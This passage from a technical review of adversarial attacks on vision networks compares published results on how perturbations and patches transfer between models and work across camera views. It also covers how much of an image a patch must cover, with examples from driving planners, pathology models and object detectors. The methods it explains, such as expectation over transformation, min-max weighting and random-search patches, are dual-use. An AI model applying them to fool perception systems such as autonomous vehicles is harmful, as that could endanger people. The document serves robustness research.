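Results on a simulated highway were similar, with success rates of 61.7% to 74.3% for transferred patches. The often-quoted transfer rates of 73% to 91% are ratios of the success rate on the target system to the success rate on the system the patch was computed on. A patch therefore looks more transferable if it does poorly on its own system. On Dolphins, the LeapVAD patch has a ratio of 0.91 and the OmniDrive patch 0.73, although their success rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points. The published ratio for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive is 0.85, but the stated formula gives 1.01, which means the patch did slightly better on OmniDrive than on its own system.

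The patch computed for all three systems fools each of them 8 to 15 percentage points less often than a patch computed for that system alone, which quantifies the trade-off in the pathology experiment. More surprisingly, its average of 65.9% is hardly above the 64.7% that patches from a single other system achieve. The three systems may share most of their weaknesses, or they may often recommend driving on in these scenes regardless of what is on the bus shelter. The rate without a patch would help to distinguish these explanations, but the transfer tables don't include it.

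Networks can share a weakness without being fooled by the same perturbation. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed list of possible routes and drive the one with the highest score. With a budget of 8/255 on the front camera, the attack degraded every planner's driving in all test scenarios and raised collision rates to between 26% and 51%. These results show only that the method works across planners, because the attacker had full access and computed a new perturbation for every planner and every frame. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the transfer of perturbations within one family of planners as partial.

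They also computed patches that had to work across scenes. On DiffusionDrive, one of the planners, such a patch raised the collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 38.4% for faint noise computed over the whole image for each frame. The gap partly reflects the difference between a patch and whole-image noise, so it isn't due only to requiring the patch to work across scenes.

### Near-zero transfer in targeted attacks

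Transfer fails most clearly when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In the 2026 benchmark, the basic ensemble attack made ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 output the chosen class on 98.9% to 99.7% of the images. On the four transformers, it succeeded on at most 0.9%, even with 300 steps per image, whereas the untargeted version averaged 54.4% on the transformers. A targeted attack has to make the held-out network output one specific class, rather than any of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

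Newer methods have closed much of this gap for undefended networks. L2T, which searches for effective combinations of image transformations during the attack, reached 41.5% to 93.6% on the same transformers with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. It stayed below 3% against four of the five defended networks.

### What predicts transfer

Similar architecture is the best-supported explanation for why perturbations transfer better between some networks than others. It fits the results for the close pairs in the 2016 table and for the YOLO detectors. It also fits the benchmark, where perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with momentum fooled the other three convolutional networks on 37% to 58% of the images and the transformers on 15% to 28%. But how easily a network is fooled can matter more than how similar it is to the one the perturbation was computed on. When TGR, an attack designed for transformers,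 computed perturbations on a transformer, they fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 80.3% of the images and the transformer PiT on only 61.3%.

A shared pretrained encoder is another plausible reason that perturbations transfer, but the evidence for it is weaker. Many systems add their own components to one of a few published image encoders, so a perturbation that scrambles an encoder's output could affect every system that uses it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* explains its results this way and groups Dolphins and LeapVAD as users of CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. However, its overview of the systems lists LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL, and the LeapVAD patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. Scrambling the encoder's output also doesn't always change the final decision. When Bouzidi and colleagues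 attacked only the planners' encoders, driving scores fell by 19% to 23% on three planners and not at all on DiffusionDrive.

Preprocessing matters because a perturbation is a pattern in particular pixels. The pathology models all take images of 224 by 224 pixels and cut them into small squares, by default 14 pixels wide. The perturbation often has a visible grid, which Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute to its alignment with these squares. A model that resized the image or cut it differently would disturb this alignment. All seven models are transformers, so the high transfer between them may depend partly on the shared grid. The team left convolutional networks to future work. Preprocessing can also remove a perturbation. When DiffPure was applied to the images first, the benchmark's plain ensemble attack succeeded on only 20.6% of them.

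The variety of the ensemble matters more than its size. Ghost Networks, an attack that creates many surrogates from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, averaged 24.7% on the transformers, barely more than ResNet-50 alone. Four separately designed networks averaged more than twice that. But the variety has to be relevant to the target, and min-max weighting, which gives more weight to the known network that is hardest to fool, can't make up for a kind of network missing from the ensemble.

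A larger budget makes transfer easier, as it does in the linear case. Chen and colleagues tested this on Google's Bard, a chatbot that could describe images in 2023, with perturbations computed on three public image encoders. Raising the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 increased the share of wrong descriptions from 12% to 28%. In the pathology experiment, accuracy fell steadily on all seven models as the budget grew. Success rates measured at 10/255, as in 2016, are therefore not comparable with those measured at 20/255, and neither shows how well a perturbation would work at 8/255, a common budget in robustness tests.

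Universality seems to reduce transfer, since Park and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred less well than their single-image ones. Both kinds were targeted, which makes transfer harder in any case. A universal perturbation used against an unknown network will therefore probably have a lower success rate than the rates above 90% in recent benchmarks, unless the target is as similar to the surrogate as the pathology models are to each other.

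## One perturbation for several views of an object

An attacker who wants to fool a camera often can't control where it stands. Papers on this difficulty use the word "multi-view" for three different problems:

| Problem | What the attacker changes | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | The pixels of several photographs, with the same pattern in each | The network's answer for each photograph |
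| Altered object | The object's surface | The network's answer for each picture a camera may take |
| Multi-view network | The pictures that go into one decision, with a separate pattern for each | The single answer for all the pictures together |

Shared noise stays in the same place in the image while the object turns, and the attacker has to add it after the camera takes the picture. A pattern painted on the object shrinks, tilts and partly disappears as the camera moves, but the attacker only needs access to the object. Success on one of these problems is therefore weak evidence about the others.

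### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation, the method of Athalye and colleagues, averages the attacker's objective over random changes of view. If c is the class the attacker wants and t a random transformation, the method solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log P\big(c \mid t(x+\delta)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x+\delta))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

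LAB is a colour scale on which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The method uses a number λ, rather than a fixed limit on the perturbation, to set how much visible change the attacker accepts in return for a higher probability of class c.

For a flat picture, t rescales, rotates and shifts the image, makes it lighter or darker, and adds noise. For a solid object, t renders the texture x with a random camera distance, rotation, position, lighting and background colour. In any one pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b. If g is the gradient with respect to the rendered picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg. This gradient is zero wherever the texture is hidden from the camera, so a single pose gives no information about the far side of the object.

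Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pose: assemble a batch of 40 random poses. Because new poses take a lot of computation, up to 80% of them may come from the previous batch.
2. Render: compute M and b for each new pose and draw the object.
3. Average: carry the gradient of each picture back to the texture and take the mean.
4. Update: change the texture along this mean and clip its colours to the valid range.

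A linear example shows why a perturbation that must work under more transformations tends to have to be larger. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, and a 

model scores it with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1). The camera may shift the image one pixel to the right, with the last pixel reappearing on the left. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation (ε, ε, −ε, −ε) changes the score by 4ε without the shift but has no effect with it. The perturbation (ε, 0, −ε, 0) changes the score by 2ε in both positions, and no perturbation can guarantee more. An attacker who needs a given change in both positions therefore needs an ε twice as large as for the unshifted image alone. With the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), no perturbation works in both positions, because the shift reverses its effect. Fine patterns therefore tend to cancel when the camera moves, while coarser ones keep part of their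 effect.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the ImageNet network Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target classes. They tested each flat picture under 1,000 new transformations, each rendered object in 100 new poses, and each of two 3D-printed objects in 100 photographs:

| | Correct without perturbation | Correct with perturbation | Target class with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
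| 200 textures on 10 rendered objects | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100% | 10% | 59% |

Results for the rendered objects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, and a few textures did much worse than the rest. The objects also needed about 100 times as much change as the flat pictures, measured by average LAB distance per pixel.

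For the printed objects, the random transformations also included camera noise and the printer's colour errors. Two objects are too few to estimate how often such an attack works, but they show that a printed texture can fool a network from most directions. Liu and colleagues' 2026 camouflage against object detectors uses the same approach.

### The average and the worst case

The turtle fooled the network in 98 of 100 photographs, but it failed the strict joint criterion because the network classified the other two correctly. Expectation over transformation maximises an average, so it can neglect a few difficult views. Those views make little difference if a system acts on the majority of its frames, but they can defeat the attack if one correct answer is enough to raise an alarm.

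Wang and colleagues treat the method as a special case of their min-max framework that gives every kind of transformation the same weight. Their worst-case version gives more weight to the kinds under which the network still answers correctly. It still averages over any random variants within a kind, such as rotations by different angles, so it optimises against the worst kind of transformation rather than the worst single view.

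They compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with six fixed versions of each image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and 20 steps, computing a new perturbation for every image. The table gives averaging first and min-max second, for four networks:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original image | 10.8% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 6.2% | 7.7% → 8.5% | 8.0% → 9.2% |
| Accuracy, horizontal flip | 21.9% → 18.1% | 11.6% → 8.6% | 21.9% → 14.8% | 20.5% → 13.2% |
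| Accuracy, vertical flip | 14.8% → 13.6% | 9.5% → 9.7% | 15.5% → 13.9% | 13.5% → 12.7% |
| Accuracy, changed brightness | 11.5% → 13.5% | 5.4% → 6.4% | 8.2% → 9.2% | 7.7% → 8.8% |
| Accuracy, gamma correction | 10.7% → 12.0% | 5.8% → 6.4% | 7.9% → 8.6% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Accuracy, crop | 20.0% → 16.8% | 15.9% → 12.0% | 15.4% → 13.4% | 15.9% → 13.1% |
| Average success rate | 85.1% → 85.7% | 91.1% → 91.8% | 87.3% → 88.6% | 87.7% → 89.0% |
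| Joint success rate, all six | 55.9% → 60.0% | 72.2% → 77.4% | 56.5% → 63.6% | 61.1% → 67.5% |

The averaging attack was weakest on flipped and cropped images, where the perturbation's pixels move. Changes in brightness and gamma, which adjust pixel values without moving them, made almost no difference. Min-max raised the joint rate by 4 to 7 percentage points. It also raised the average rate slightly on all four networks, so the attacker lost little success on the easy versions. The 9.39% improvement that Wang and colleagues quote is relative to the averaging result.

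If a perturbation's successes on the six versions were independent, averaging would reach a joint rate of about 44% on network C. The measured rate is 56.5%, so the failures cluster on certain images. As in the experiments with several networks, the rates include images that the network already gets wrong, which probably makes vertical flips look easier to attack than they are. Six fixed versions of a tiny photograph are also much simpler than the views of a solid object, so the experiment doesn't establish how much min-max would improve an attack like the one on the turtle.

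### Six cameras that did worse than one

Adding cameras can make an attack less successful if the attacker combines their views badly. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) kept an object's texture unchanged and searched for a position and rotation that would make Inception-v3 output a chosen wrong class. In a supplementary experiment, they placed six cameras around the object instead of one. The success rate fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat, each over 2,500 runs of at most 100 steps.

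The likely cause is the update rule. At each step, Alcorn and colleagues computed gradients for all six cameras but followed only the gradient from the camera with the lowest loss, whose view was already closest to the chosen class. Min-max instead follows the view with the highest loss. The closest view can also change from step to step, so successive updates may move the object in different directions. They were trying to increase the chance of reaching the target class, not to fool all six cameras at once, and they thought that using several cameras might still prove better with more steps. Their result is therefore evidence against following the closest view, not against averaging over views.

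In their main experiment, Inception-v3 correctly labelled the median object, with its original texture, in only 3.09% of random positions and rotations. An untargeted attack tested across such views could therefore appear to work in nearly all of them even if it had no effect. Athalye and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because they used a narrower range of poses and counted only the target class, which the network assigned to 0.01% of the unperturbed views.

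### Perspective changes that improve transfer

Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use random changes of perspective for a different purpose: to make a perturbation of a single photograph fool networks they have no access to. At each of ten steps, they make 20 copies of the perturbed image, distort each one as if the camera had moved in front of a flat print, and average the gradients. Averaging should make the perturbation depend less on exact pixel positions, just as using several surrogates should make it depend less on any one network.

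To distort a copy, Liang and colleagues move the four corners of the image at random and calculate the 3 × 3 matrix that maps the old corners to the new ones. The eight coordinates of the new corners determine the matrix's eight free entries. Four independently placed corners form a parallelogram only about once in 70,000 draws, so simpler distortions such as plain shifts would almost never occur. To make them more common, Liang and colleagues draw fewer corners at random in 60% of cases and calculate the others from those.

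With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the success rate on ConViT, a transformer, depended strongly on the type of distortion:

| Distortion | Success rate on ConViT |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| Elastic warping | 23.0% |
| Thin-plate splines, a smooth warping | 37.5% |
| Affine, which keeps parallel lines parallel | 41.3% |
| Perspective | 49.3% |

Elastic warping can produce more varied images than a change of perspective, but it helped much less, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Liang and colleagues suggest that warping disturbs the gradient's direction because it doesn't preserve the image's structure.

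The advantage over earlier transfer attacks is smaller. The perspective attack succeeded on an average of 82.9% of the images across eight networks, including the surrogate, compared with 82.2% for SID, the best earlier method. With 1,000 test images, this 0.7-point difference is too small to rank the two methods reliably. Mixing them raised the average to 85.5%.

Liang and colleagues describe the change of viewpoint only as a geometric motivation, and they apply all distortions digitally. They report success rates for the undistorted photograph, which don't show whether the perturbation would still work after a real camera movement. Distorting a photograph of a solid object also can't reveal the sides that the photograph doesn't show.

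### One noise pattern for five rendered objects

Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *One Noise to Rule Them All*, added the same noise to several pictures of an object. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in small steps, updates an image. Ergezer and colleagues update the noise instead. For views x₁ to x_K of an object with label y, one update is

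$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta \textstyle\sum_{k} L(\theta, x_k+\delta, y)\Big)\Big)$$

The implementation also includes a term for the size of the noise. Every picture contains the same noise δ, so the gradient with respect to δ is the sum of the gradients for the separate pictures. The method is therefore close to Shafahi and colleagues' averaged loss for universal perturbations, but with views of one object instead of unrelated photographs. Ergezer and colleagues found that a single pass was enough, so the attack is essentially one FGSM step on the summed loss. They start δ at random values between −0.01 and 0.01 because starting from zero can make the calculation unstable.

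They rendered a baseball, a dining table, a lemon, a shovel and a tractor from ten directions each, keeping the light in the same position relative to the camera. They used five views of each object to compute the noise and the other five to test it, for a total of 25 training and 25 test views. The only network they used was MobileNetV2. For FGSM and BIM, they computed a separate noise pattern on each training view and added it to a different test view.

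The results below are scores for the correct label, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. The budget ε appears to be a percentage of the pixel range, so the common limit of 8/255 would be about 3.

| ε | Training: FGSM | Training: BIM | Training: shared | Test: FGSM | Test: BIM | Test: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
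| 1 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ergezer and colleagues call these numbers accuracies, but accuracy on 25 pictures can only be a multiple of 0.04. They are more likely the average probabilities that the network gave to the correct label. If so, we can't work out from them how many pictures it got wrong.

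The evidence for sharing is strongest at the smallest budget, ε = 0.5, where FGSM lowered the score by 0.57 on the training views but by only 0.09 on the test views. The shared noise lowered it by 0.40 on the training views and 0.18 on the test views. It kept more of its effect on new views, as perturbations computed on several networks do on a held-out network.

The overall ranking is much less certain. On test views, the shared noise leads at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 3, while FGSM leads at 5, 10 and 15. Averaged over all nine rows, including the one without an attack, the test scores are 0.32 for the shared noise, 0.33 for FGSM and 0.41 for BIM. The first two differ by less than 0.005 before rounding. The FGSM score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 when the budget doubled from 0.5 to 1, so differences of a few hundredths, such as those at 3 and 5, may be due to chance.

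The comparison with BIM is even weaker, because BIM probably used too small a step size or too few steps. It barely affected its own training views at small budgets, although an iterated attack normally does much better than a single step on the picture it was computed for. Random noise of the same strength would also have been a useful comparison, especially at the larger budgets.

At small budgets, noise computed on five views may work better on new views than noise computed on one, but the study tested only five objects on one network, with no repeated runs. Ergezer and colleagues also say the method enables attacks in 3D space, but they added the noise only to finished pictures, not to an object's surface.

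### One pattern for a whole drive

The frames of a drive are also related views, and there are many more of them. Earlier attacks such as DeepBillboard and PhysGAN altered a roadside billboard so that a driving network would steer wrongly throughout a sequence of frames. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) instead adds one faint pattern across the whole of every frame. The manuscript carries a placeholder for a 2023 journal issue, so the work may predate 2026.

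The networks they attack output numbers for steering and acceleration instead of a class. Let m(x) be one of these outputs and d = ±1 the direction in which the attacker wants to push it. The attack minimises the following loss, summed over all frames:

$$L(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\exp\Big(-\frac{d}{\beta}\big(m(x+\delta)-m(x)\big)\Big)$$

The loss falls as the output moves in the chosen direction. Because of the exponential, frames in which the output has moved least contribute the largest error signal, so the attack somewhat favours difficult frames without explicitly weighting them. The adaptive weights in *UniAda* instead balance steering against acceleration, by reducing the weight of whichever loss falls faster.

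Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested the attack on 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames, seven from a simulator and seven from real roads. The largest allowed change was 2 or 5 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, well below the budgets in most transfer experiments. They compared it with DeepManeuver, which they allowed to alter the whole image. The average steering errors for the three driving networks were:

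| Network | *UniAda* | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2° | 22.6° |
| CILR | 25.6° | 17.0° |
| MotionTransformer | 3.5° | 0.6° |

Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h. DeepManeuver was designed to attack only the steering, so it gives no comparison for speed.

These errors are large for such small changes, but the attacker had full access to the network and computed each pattern for the video on which it was then tested. The pattern is universal only within that video, whose frames look much alike, and the reported errors don't show whether it would work on another drive. The videos are also fixed recordings. On a real road, a steering error of 29° would change the frames the camera records next, and the pattern would have to work on frames the attacker had never recorded.

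### Networks that take several views at once

Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, attacked a network that classifies a shape from twelve pictures taken at 30° intervals around it. The same convolutional layers process each picture. For each feature, the network then keeps the largest value across the twelve pictures, and its remaining layers classify the result. Without an attack, it assigned 94.5% of the test shapes to the correct one of 40 classes.

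When a network keeps only the largest value of each feature across several pictures, an attacker who alters one picture can add misleading features but can't remove those that also appear in the others. If a feature has the values 5, 4 and 1 in three pictures, altering the first can't lower the result below 4, but raising any one of the values above 5 raises the result.

Sun and Sun used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and computed a separate perturbation for each picture. In their two-stage attack, they computed the perturbations on networks that each took only one of the views, then fed the altered pictures to the multi-view network. Altering one picture lowered that network's accuracy by at most 0.41 percentage points, while altering all twelve lowered it by 28 to 31 points. When they used the multi-view network's own gradients and altered every picture, accuracy fell by more than 60 points, to about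 30%.

Sun and Sun conclude that multi-view networks are more robust than single-view ones, whose accuracy fell by 58 to 69 points. Part of that comparison is unequal, because they had full access to the single-view networks they attacked, while their two-stage attack on the multi-view network relied only on transfer. With full access and all twelve pictures altered, the multi-view network lost about as much accuracy as the single-view networks. It is more robust against an attacker who can alter only one or a few of the pictures.

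## How much of the image a patch must cover

Published figures for how much of an image a patch must cover to work reliably range from less than 1% to about 35%. The experiments differ in how many images and positions the patch must work for, whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and whether the attacker knows the network.

### From side length to coverage

Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. A square patch with sides of s pixels covers s²/50,176 of such an image, so doubling its sides quadruples its coverage:

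| Side in pixels | 20 | 32 | 40 | 50 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 8.2% | 18.4% |

How much of an image a patch covers depends on the image's size as well as the patch's. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers 19.9% of a 224 by 224 image but only 5.8% of a 416 by 416 image, a common input size for object detectors. On a 28 by 28 MNIST image, even a 5 by 5 patch covers 3.2%.

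A patch's size can mean its share of the image's side length or its share of the image's area. A patch with sides a tenth as long as the image's covers 1% of it, while a patch that covers 10% has sides of 71 pixels, about a third of the image's. Brown and colleagues describe their patch sizes as fractions of the image size, which could mean either. Later papers that cite their results, including *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) and *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), treat them as fractions of the area.

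The share of the image a patch covers also depends on its shape. In a 224-pixel image, a round patch 50 pixels across covers 3.9%, while a square one of the same width covers 5.0%. An adversarial frame, which changes only a strip along the image's border, covers more than one might expect from its width: 3.5% if the strip is two pixels wide and 10.4% if it is six.

### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues optimised a patch p to make networks answer "toaster":

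$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log P\big(\text{toaster} \mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

This is expectation over transformation. A applies a random rotation and scaling t to the patch, then pastes it into a random training image x at a random location l. Because of the logarithm, raising the toaster probability from 0.001 to 0.01 on one image counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1 on another, so the optimisation continues to give weight to images where the patch performs badly.

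"Adversarial Patch" trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and averaged its success rate over all five. For comparison, it trained other patches on single networks. To test transfer, it trained a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. As a control, it pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, it used 400 random test images, with the patch at a random location in each. With 400 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

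The success rates appear only as curves in a graph, so every quoted figure is an estimate made by eye. Karmon and colleagues estimated that a patch for known networks must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. Croce and colleagues estimated a low success rate at about 5% coverage, similar to the 0% to 3.3% they measured for their own patches on an unknown network. These estimates don't conflict, because the second is for transfer to networks the patch wasn't made for.

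The toaster picture did much worse than the optimised patches, so the patches do more than add a toaster to the scene. The success rate is averaged over five networks, so it doesn't show how often a patch fooled all five at once. The held-out test may also have been fairly easy. If the fifth network was VGG-16 or VGG-19, the patch had been trained on the other, which has nearly the same architecture.

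Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign. Karmon and colleagues estimate from the graph that a disguised patch must cover about 35% of the image for similar success, since the disguise limits the attacker's choice of pixel values.

In a physical test, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker also worked on a phone app that the researchers hadn't used in training, but only when it took up a significant part of the picture. They hadn't corrected for the printer's colour errors, so the app may have required a larger sticker partly because of the printing and partly because its network was unknown.

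Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, give success rates by patch size in numbers. They tested patches for five target classes on three ImageNet networks. The averages over the five classes are:

| Network | 32 × 32 (2.0%) | 48 × 48 (4.6%) | 64 × 64 (8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 47% | 83% | 96% |
| GoogLeNet | 36% | 70% | 78% |
| DenseNet-161 | 3% | 10% | 36% |

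This is weak evidence on the exact values, because Sen and Dasgupta don't explain how they optimised the patches. Their description reads as if they pasted in ordinary pictures, but Brown and colleagues' control experiment makes it unlikely that ordinary pictures would work so well. The results still show that the area a patch needs depends heavily on the target class. On ResNet-34, the "computer keyboard" patch succeeded 0.04% of the time at 32 pixels, 68% at 48 and 93% at 64. On GoogLeNet at 64 pixels, the balloon patch succeeded 99% of the time and the rooster patch 1%. A curve for toasters alone therefore can't give a general figure.

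### One image and the best position

A patch can be much smaller if it only has to work on one image and the attacker can choose where to put it. Croce and colleagues studied this case with random search, which needs the network's class scores but no gradients:

1. Start: fill the patch with randomly coloured squares and place it somewhere in the image.
2. Propose: recolour a small square inside the patch or, less often, move the whole patch.
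3. Compare: query the network and keep the change only if it lowers the attacker's loss.
4. Refine: repeat with smaller and smaller changes until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

A patch that covers 0.8% of the image is often enough for an untargeted attack. With a patch of that size (20 by 20 pixels) and up to 10,000 queries per image, one attack made VGG-16 misclassify 87.8% of the images and ResNet-50 79.5%. An attack with full access to the gradients reached 98.3% and 82.2%.

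The targeted attacks used patches of 40 by 40 pixels, or 3.2% of the image. The gradient attack made the two networks output a randomly chosen class on 99.4% and 94.8% of the images. Random search succeeded on only 72.7% and 55.6%, even with 50,000 queries per image. The success of a small patch thus depends partly on access to the network's gradients.

An attack can work without touching the object, by changing only a frame around the edge of the image. With full access to the network, a frame two pixels wide (3.5% of the image) always produced a wrong answer, and one three pixels wide (5.3%) always produced the class the attacker chose.

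Being able to choose the patch's position helps an attacker a lot. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) tried every possible position on MNIST digits and counted a success if any of them led to the target class, which they drew from the classes the network considered least likely. The success rate was 19% with a 4 × 4 patch (2.0% of the image), 45% with 6 × 6 (4.6%) and 80% with 8 × 8 (8.2%). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it was 27% with 4 × 4, 50% with 5 × 5 and 60% with 6 × 6.

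A 6 × 6 patch has 529 possible positions on a digit. On the images that McCoyd and colleagues could attack, an average of 41 of these positions worked. An attacker who had to place the patch at random, rather than choose its position, would therefore succeed on about 3.5% of all the digits instead of 45%, even with a new patch for each image and position.

A digit needs a larger share of its pixels changed than a photograph does. One likely reason is that coverage doesn't account for resolution. A 6 × 6 patch on a grey digit gives the attacker 36 adjustable values, while a 40 × 40 patch on a colour photograph gives 4,800. Fort's experiments, in which higher resolution made shared perturbations easier to find, are consistent with this explanation. The digit and photograph networks also differ in their number of classes and in how sharply they distinguish between those classes.

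Karmon and colleagues placed patches of 42 by 42 pixels, 2.0% of the image, near the corners of photographs to avoid covering the main object. Inception-v3 gave the target class the highest probability in 91% of attempts, and its top prediction changed from the original in 98%. However, the patches contained values far outside the range that an image file or a camera can record. Moving a patch by a single pixel also restored the original prediction with high confidence.

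### Any image and any position

To make a universal patch, Karmon and colleagues sampled a new image and location at each step, much as Brown and colleagues did. They used 100 training images and made a patch for each of 14 target classes. Their loss raised the target's logit and lowered that of the currently leading class. With pixel values in the valid range, the patches made Inception-v3 output the target class in 74.1% of attempts on new images, again while covering 2.0% of the image. All these tests placed the patch in the bottom right corner, so the rate doesn't show how well the patches would work elsewhere.

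A patch's success depended on the target class and the image. On pictures of bananas, the baseball patch succeeded 98% of the time and the volcano patch 6%. Almost every patch failed on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a class with a distinctive local texture, such as a baseball's stitching, more easily than a class that depends on overall shape.

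Croce and colleagues tested universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels for ten target classes, at 100 random positions in each of 500 images. Patches computed with gradients from the attacked network caused it to assign the target class to new images 99.6% of the time on VGG-16 and 94.9% on ResNet-50. A patch computed on ResNet-50 succeeded 3.3% of the time on VGG-16, and one computed on VGG-16 never succeeded on ResNet-50. Frames six pixels wide worked equally well on the network they were computed on and never succeeded on the other.

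Random search could use queries instead of gradients here too. It tested each proposed change on 30 images and ran for 100,000 steps, or three million classifications for one patch. The best versions succeeded about 73% of the time on VGG-16 and 30% on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, one version produced patches that succeeded 92.5% of the time for "digital clock" and never for "colobus", a monkey.

*ImageNet-Patch* uses patches of the same size, 50 by 50 pixels, but trains each one on three networks at once. The patches produced the target class for 25.6% of the images on AlexNet, 43.1% on ResNet-18 and 61.0% on SqueezeNet. On twelve networks not used in training, the rates ranged from 0.3% to 10.6%.

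At the same coverage of 5.0%, targeted success falls from above 94% on one known network to between 26% and 61% on three known networks, and to at most 11% on unknown ones. Sharing is only one cause of the first drop, because the experiments also differed in other ways. *ImageNet-Patch* used 20 training images per patch and rotated the patches by up to 22.5 degrees, while Croce and colleagues used 200 images and changed only the position. These differences are a much weaker explanation for the second drop, which appears in both experiments.

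The benchmark's patches also caused untargeted errors on unknown networks, lowering accuracy from 69.7% to 46.9% on GoogLeNet and from 73.7% to 54.1% on MobileNet. Some of these errors occur because the patch hides part of the object. The team could predict a network's accuracy closely from its accuracy on normal images when the patches were random, but less closely when they were optimised.

### Hiding objects from a detector

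Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, tried to make the object detector YOLOv3 miss every object in an image. For each image, they compared the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch to the number detected with a plain white patch of the same size in the same position. Their success rate is the average share of objects that the adversarial patch hides beyond those the white patch hides.

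On images of 416 by 416 pixels, patches smaller than 60 by 60 (2.1% of the image) succeeded at most 50% of the time. Patches of 100 by 100 (5.8%) succeeded more than 90% of the time, and larger ones, up to 140 by 140 (11.3%), raised the rate only slightly. The test used only eight images, so the sizes at which the rate crosses 50% and 90% are approximate.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues used 5,000 images and patches of 100 by 100 pixels to test the effect of position. A patch trained and tested at the centre of the image had a 95% success rate. When they moved it by one pixel, the rate fell to about 18%. Karmon and colleagues saw a similar effect on single photographs. Training at random positions gave a success rate of 72.1%, and varying the position within each training batch raised this to 73.5%. That last gain is too small to be meaningful, because runs with different random numbers differed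 by up to 3.75 percentage points.

No one can place a printed patch to the nearest pixel, so the 95% means little in practice. Printed patches trained only on shifts also failed to make any object vanish. After the team added changes in colour, brightness, rotation and size to the training, the success rate averaged 56.1%.

### What each demand costs in area

The table below sets these results side by side. "New" images are ones that the attacker didn't use to compute the patch.

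| Images | Position | Aim | Networks | Coverage | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Chosen by attacker | Any wrong class | One, known | 0.8% | 82–98% | Croce and colleagues |
| One | Chosen by attacker | Chosen class | One, known | 3.2% | 95–99% | Croce and colleagues |
| One digit | Best of all | Chosen class | One, known | 4.6% | 45% | McCoyd and colleagues |
| New | Fixed corner | Chosen class | One, known | 2.0% | 74% | Karmon and colleagues |
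| New | Random | Chosen class | One, known | 5.0% | 95–100% | Croce and colleagues |
| New | Random | Chosen class | Three, known | 5.0% | 26–61% | *ImageNet-Patch* |
| New | Random | Chosen class | Known | About 10% (graph) | About 90% (graph) | Brown and colleagues |
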